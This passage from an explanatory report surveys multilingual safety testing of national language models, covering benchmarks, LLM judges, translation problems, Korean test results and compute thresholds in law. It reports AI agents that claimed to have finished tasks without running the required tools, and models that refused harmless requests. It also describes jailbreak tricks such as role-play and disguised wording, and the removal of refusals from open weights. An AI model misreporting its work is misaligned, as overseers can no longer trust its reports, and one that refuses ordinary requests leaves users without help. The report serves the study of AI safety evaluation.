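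A general reluctance to refuse doesn't explain this remaining weakness. Like the smaller model, the larger one ended up refusing most harmless but suspicious-looking requests (67.6%), although Xu and colleagues consider some of those refusals legitimate. They also tested copies of the models with refusal removed, because anyone who downloads open weights can remove it. They consider the models' limited capability the main protection against malicious use.

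Most of these scores are weak evidence about safety in languages other than English. The exception among the main safety results for version 1.5 is a multilingual test of how often a model continues a text in a toxic way. Both models did so more often than their predecessors, with the rate rising from 4.7% to 7.9% for the smaller model and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the larger one. The developers had also tested the first version on LinguaSafe, which measures safety in 12 languages, but the main safety results for version 1.5 don't include it.

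## Who tests national models for safety, and in which languages?

Most safety scores for national and adapted models come from the models' own developers or from small academic tests, and most are for English. Outside evaluators have also tested some national models, for example in South Korea, but that country's safety institute has published little about individual models. Most safety tests cover only a few languages, and laws require testing for severe risks only above a size that few national models reach.

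### Which languages do safety tests cover?

Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. Public tests for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English.

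These tests are hard to extend to other languages. Writing and grading a question about dangerous pathogens in Thai takes someone who knows both biology and Thai. The questions can contain dangerous details, and each translator, translation service or annotation platform that handles them adds a risk of a leak. Export controls may also restrict who can see the questions.

AILuminate, a widely used safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a similar imbalance. It covers 12 kinds of hazard in English and French, with limited coverage of Chinese. MLCommons is researching versions for other languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

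### The institutes' joint test

Nine government safety institutes and similar offices have jointly tried to extend safety testing to more languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

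The partners translated English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing over 6,000 translations. The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around a model's instructions (jailbreaking). Some prompts were harmless, to check that the models still answered ordinary questions. Reviewers judged each answer acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant.

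The two models were the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, which is a national model by Chae and colleagues' broad definition. But the results appear only under the names Model A and Model B, so readers can't tell which scores are Mistral's. It's also slightly unclear which Mistral model was tested, because Vij and colleagues give both models 20 to 30 billion parameters, while the open version of Mistral Large available at the time had 123 billion.

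On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with only about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. Privacy was an exception, because both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

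These figures are only indicative. They come from a single run per language, most languages had few people checking them, and the Cantonese and Farsi tests used only some of the prompts. The models also rarely replied in Cantonese. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score largely reflects its English and Mandarin answers.

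A model can also pass a test because it misunderstands the prompt. One French prompt instructed the model to avoid technical topics such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled sentence about the first crewed Moon landing. The model mistakenly decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world, so it didn't break the rule. A weak national model could pass many tests this way in its less familiar languages.

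### Can another model judge the answers?

The institutes had a third language model rate the answers before people reviewed them. People disagreed with 18.9% of the model's Japanese ratings, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. They disagreed with 5% or less in each of the other four languages. The French figure is uncertain because the French institute's own chapter reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable.

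In Japanese, the judge disagreed with people more often than the models' results differed between English and other languages. A team relying only on the judge could easily miss a real safety gap or report one that didn't exist.

Most often, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named person could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer did not.

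The judge also missed refusals that didn't come at the start of a response. In Farsi, the models often explained themselves before declining, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem rude. If other judges also miss these refusals, some published compliance rates are too high for languages where models decline indirectly.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), from the American data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, compared judges for *ROK-FORTRESS*, their test with English and Korean prompts. They tried every possible group of three from 24 judge configurations, 2,024 in all, and used each group's majority verdict. The best group for the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.88 against human ratings. On prompts rewritten in Korean for a Korean setting, the same group scored only 0.75, while a group with two Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open, scored 0.86.

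National models can therefore be useful as judges even where they aren't the strongest models. But the three judges that Lee and colleagues finally chose for all the prompts include HyperCLOVA X, which was also being tested, so it helped to grade itself. The other two judges could outvote it, and the researchers chose judges from three countries partly to limit such bias.

### Why translating an English test isn't enough

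MLCommons asks regional partners to write prompts for their own cultures for its new test. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) explains why with the example of a user who asks whether a clock would make a good retirement present for a Chinese colleague. In Mandarin, "giving a clock" (*sòng zhōng*) sounds like a phrase for seeing someone off at a funeral, so a good answer should mention that the present could offend. A literal English translation loses the pun that makes the question sensitive. By March 2026 the partners had produced over 7,000 prompts from four places, each with an image.

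Local law can also change what a prompt tests. The Canadian reviewers in the joint test found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer served its purpose, because the copyright expired in Canada in 2016. A model that helped the user copy the poem would have done nothing wrong under Canadian law.

Plain translation errors are a third problem. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers rate 945 prompts from MultiJail, a common multilingual safety test, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated about 11% as poor or having noticeable problems. One translation had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so a harmless answer about warming up a car may count as a failure.

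To find out how much such errors matter, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method that exam boards use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. They estimated the chance of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is how safe the model is in general, and δ adjusts that for the language. β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how much harder the language makes all prompts, and τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

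Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If Thai makes every prompt slightly harder (γ = 0.5), the chance falls to 82%. If a mistranslation also adds a τ of 1.5 to one prompt, the chance for that prompt falls further, to 50%. A simple failure rate would combine these two causes, but a developer needs to fix the first by improving the model's Thai safety training and the second by correcting the prompt.

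The researchers tested 61 configurations of closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in MultiJail's ten languages, with ten answers to each prompt. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ and mattered mainly for a few extreme prompts, including the one about the car. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution, in 12 of 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations. The sample is small, but it suggests that better translation would solve only part of the problem.

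Their results also show that English is not always the safest language. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the models failed most often in English. xAI's Grok models, for example, gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Incomprehension explained little of this gap, since it affected only 2.2% of Grok's answers. The results are good evidence that a model's weakest language has to be measured. How often that language is English remains uncertain, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models with different settings, and Grok accounts for 16 of those 22 configurations.

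### Changing the language and the country separately

*ROK-FORTRESS* avoids one weakness of translated tests by changing the setting as well as the language. It has 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. For 670 of them, experts prepared English and Korean versions for each of two settings, the United States and South Korea. A question about Groom Lake, an American military test site, becomes one about the Anheung Test Site in Korea. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, to detect models that refuse too much.

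Scores run from 0 to 100 and rise with the amount and severity of harmful detail in the answers. Suppose a model scores 40 on English prompts set in the United States and 28 on their Korean translations. When the prompts are set in Korea, it scores 34 in English and 29 in Korean. Someone who only translated the American prompts would conclude that using Korean lowers the harm score by 12 points, but in a Korean setting it lowers the score by only 5, a difference of 7 points. Two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, had real differences of 7.7 and 7.0 points, while HyperCLOVA X and Solar Open had no real difference.

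Overall, Korean text made the answers less harmful. For prompts without a local setting, scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and they were lower for 12 of the 14 models. This seems to contradict the many studies in which models comply more outside English.

The wording of the prompts explains much of the disagreement. Red-teamers, who write attacks to expose a model's weaknesses, had refined these prompts against American models, using role-play, disguised wording and emotional appeals. Some of those tricks probably work less well after translation. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and asked for the harmful content directly, the average difference between languages shrank to about 1 point. Five foreign open models now complied 6 points more often in Korean, while closed models still complied 4.5 points less often. HyperCLOVA X complied 15 points less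 often in Korean, and K-EXAONE and Solar Open hardly changed.

The lower scores in Korean also have a downside, because the models refused more harmless requests than they did in English, in some cases about twice as many. A public agency might accept extra refusals of questions about explosives, but not if its model also refused ordinary questions about security or crime.

### Which national models have outsiders tested?

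*ROK-FORTRESS* is useful evidence on national models because it tests four of them by name, with a government institute involved. Solar Open's harm scores were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2 and K-EXAONE had notably higher scores, in the same range as DeepSeek and Mistral models. The attacks were designed to work on American models, so the Korean models might do worse against attacks designed for them.

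In August 2026, the South Korean government narrowed its national model competition to teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). *ROK-FORTRESS* covers models from LG (K-EXAONE) and Upstage (Solar Open), but none from SK Telecom.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 but released only their names and the subjects of the tests, according to the ZDNet Korea article *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). The main exception was the internet company Kakao's Kanana model, which the institute assessed with a Korean standards body.

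People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that the institute may have been reluctant to reveal how far models from the national competition lag behind those of the largest foreign companies. If so, the government has a reason not to publish the weaknesses of models it funds. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, now plans to publish as much as possible unless the company concerned objects, but developers with poor results would have the most reason to object. Some models may also stay anonymous.

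The institute published its first detailed report in June 2026, on joint work with Singapore into whether AI agents leak sensitive data. The work also found an honesty problem in some agents, which claimed to have finished a task without running the tools it required. But the report doesn't name the models, labelling them only A, B and C.

정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reports that in October 2026 the institute was testing the latest Korean and foreign models for risks in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action. Under an agreement with OpenAI, it will also use its own Korean test data to check for safety and hallucination. Running the same questions on HyperCLOVA X and K-EXAONE would show whether the domestic models invent fewer facts in Korean than the foreign ones.

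### What does the law require?

Laws on general-purpose models mostly base their strictest duties on the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, including against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice applies only to providers of these models. Providers of smaller models mainly have to document them, respect copyright and summarise the training data, and the documentation duties are lighter for open-source models.

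South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks, but its enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as high.

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the larger Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens would need

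6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is below both thresholds. The same model would have to be trained on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold. For scale, the table also applies the formula to Japanese models from earlier sections, though EU law would apply to them only if someone offered them in the EU.

| Training | Operations | Share of EU line | Share of Korean line |
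|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow: 13 billion parameters, 100 billion extra tokens | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| LLM-jp: 13 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 0.23% | 0.023% |
| Llama 2, Swallow's base: 13 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6.3% |

Most national models trained from scratch are smaller than this, so they probably fall below both thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable or influential as the largest ones.

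For adapted models, the law also has to decide who is responsible. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed that someone who modifies a general-purpose model should normally count as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Swallow's extra training used 5% of the computation used to train Llama 2. A European team that adapted a model on that scale would not normally take on a provider's duties, and even if it did, those duties would cover only the modification.

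This rule spares small teams a lot of paperwork, but even light fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the amount of computation doesn't indicate whether an adapted model needs another safety test. Even if Meta tested Llama thoroughly in English, nobody would have a legal duty as a model provider to test the Thai version.

Other duties depend on what a system does. The EU and South Korean laws both have special rules for sensitive uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and these apply to models of any size. For a national model, these rules may matter more than the compute thresholds.

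### How much testing does a small model need?

There is a good case for testing national models lightly. A national model of 8 or 70 billion parameters is much less capable than the best open models, so it adds little to what a malicious person can already do. Someone who wants help with a weapon would do better to download a stronger model than one built for Greek or Thai. Xu and colleagues make the same argument about Apertus. Expensive tests for catastrophic risk could also take money from the data and language experts that a small project needs more.

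The argument is weaker for local knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some technical knowledge is mainly available in languages other than English, and that the same answer can be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials. A model trained on a lot of local text might give dangerous help that an English test wouldn't detect. The brief recommends comparing what a person can do with the model to what they could do with a search engine in that language. For most small models, this comparison would probably confirm that the added risk is low, and a short check on a few local topics should be enough to find the exceptions.

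The stronger case for testing is that everyday errors, such as a false answer about a deadline or an allowance, can cause harm even without a malicious user. Lu and colleagues describe governments using language models to answer citizens' questions, help with policy analysis and work with legal documents, and they warn that officials and the public increasingly trust the output when making decisions. Singapore's Phoenix, for example, was trained on material that includes government policies and legal texts.

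In calibration tests by Du and colleagues, for example, 5% of the English answers that passed a confidence threshold were wrong, compared with 10% of the Tamil answers at the same threshold. If an office automatically accepted 100,000 answers a month in each language, English speakers would get 5,000 wrong answers and Tamil speakers 10,000. Tests for weapons or cyberattacks would not reveal this difference, which would be just as large if the model were far below every legal threshold.

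A small national model can reasonably skip most of the tests designed for the largest models, but it still needs some testing. The tests it needs depend mostly on its use. A model that helps officials search an archive needs less testing than one that tells people whether they can claim a benefit. The benefits model needs tests of factual accuracy, calibration and admitting ignorance in each language the service offers. It also needs a basic refusal test after every round of adaptation.

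### Promises and plans for wider coverage

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The two commitments concern data on how people use AI and testing in more languages and cultures. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, as well as the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The commitments therefore cover developers of national models as well as their foreign competitors.

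The commitments are voluntary, as Fortune (2026) notes. Tech Policy Press describes the second commitment as a clear but nonbinding requirement for developers to test their models in several languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes weaker wording, under which companies and governments would work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages. This would let a company help build a Tamil test and still release a model without running the test on it.

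Since nobody can test everything in 7,000 languages, the Frontier Model Forum suggests three levels of coverage. A group of priority languages would get full tests, more languages would get basic ones, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety check and some research funding. Tests of attempts to get around safeguards would need to cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language, including one with few users.

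A worldwide ranking like this could leave small languages with the least testing, even when a government is about to use a model in one of them. Tajik would probably get only a minimum check, though it matters most to an official in Tajikistan. National institutes could correct this by taking full responsibility for testing their own languages and sharing the rest of the work.

The joint test suggests this is feasible. Testing two models on all 699 prompts would give reviewers about 1,400 answers to check per language, which a small team could manage. The prompts and the testing software are already public, so another country could add its language without starting from scratch. Scale AI plans something similar with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, starting with tests on Singapore law and releasing some of them publicly where possible.

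Developers may train on the questions in public tests, deliberately or by accident. Translating the questions doesn't solve this, because a model trained on the English version may recognise the Thai one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore favours regularly adding new questions, protecting some test sets, and using shared but restricted systems for the most dangerous subjects. Questions about benefits or school exams don't carry that danger, so institutes could publish most of them and keep a few hundred private to check whether a good score is genuine.
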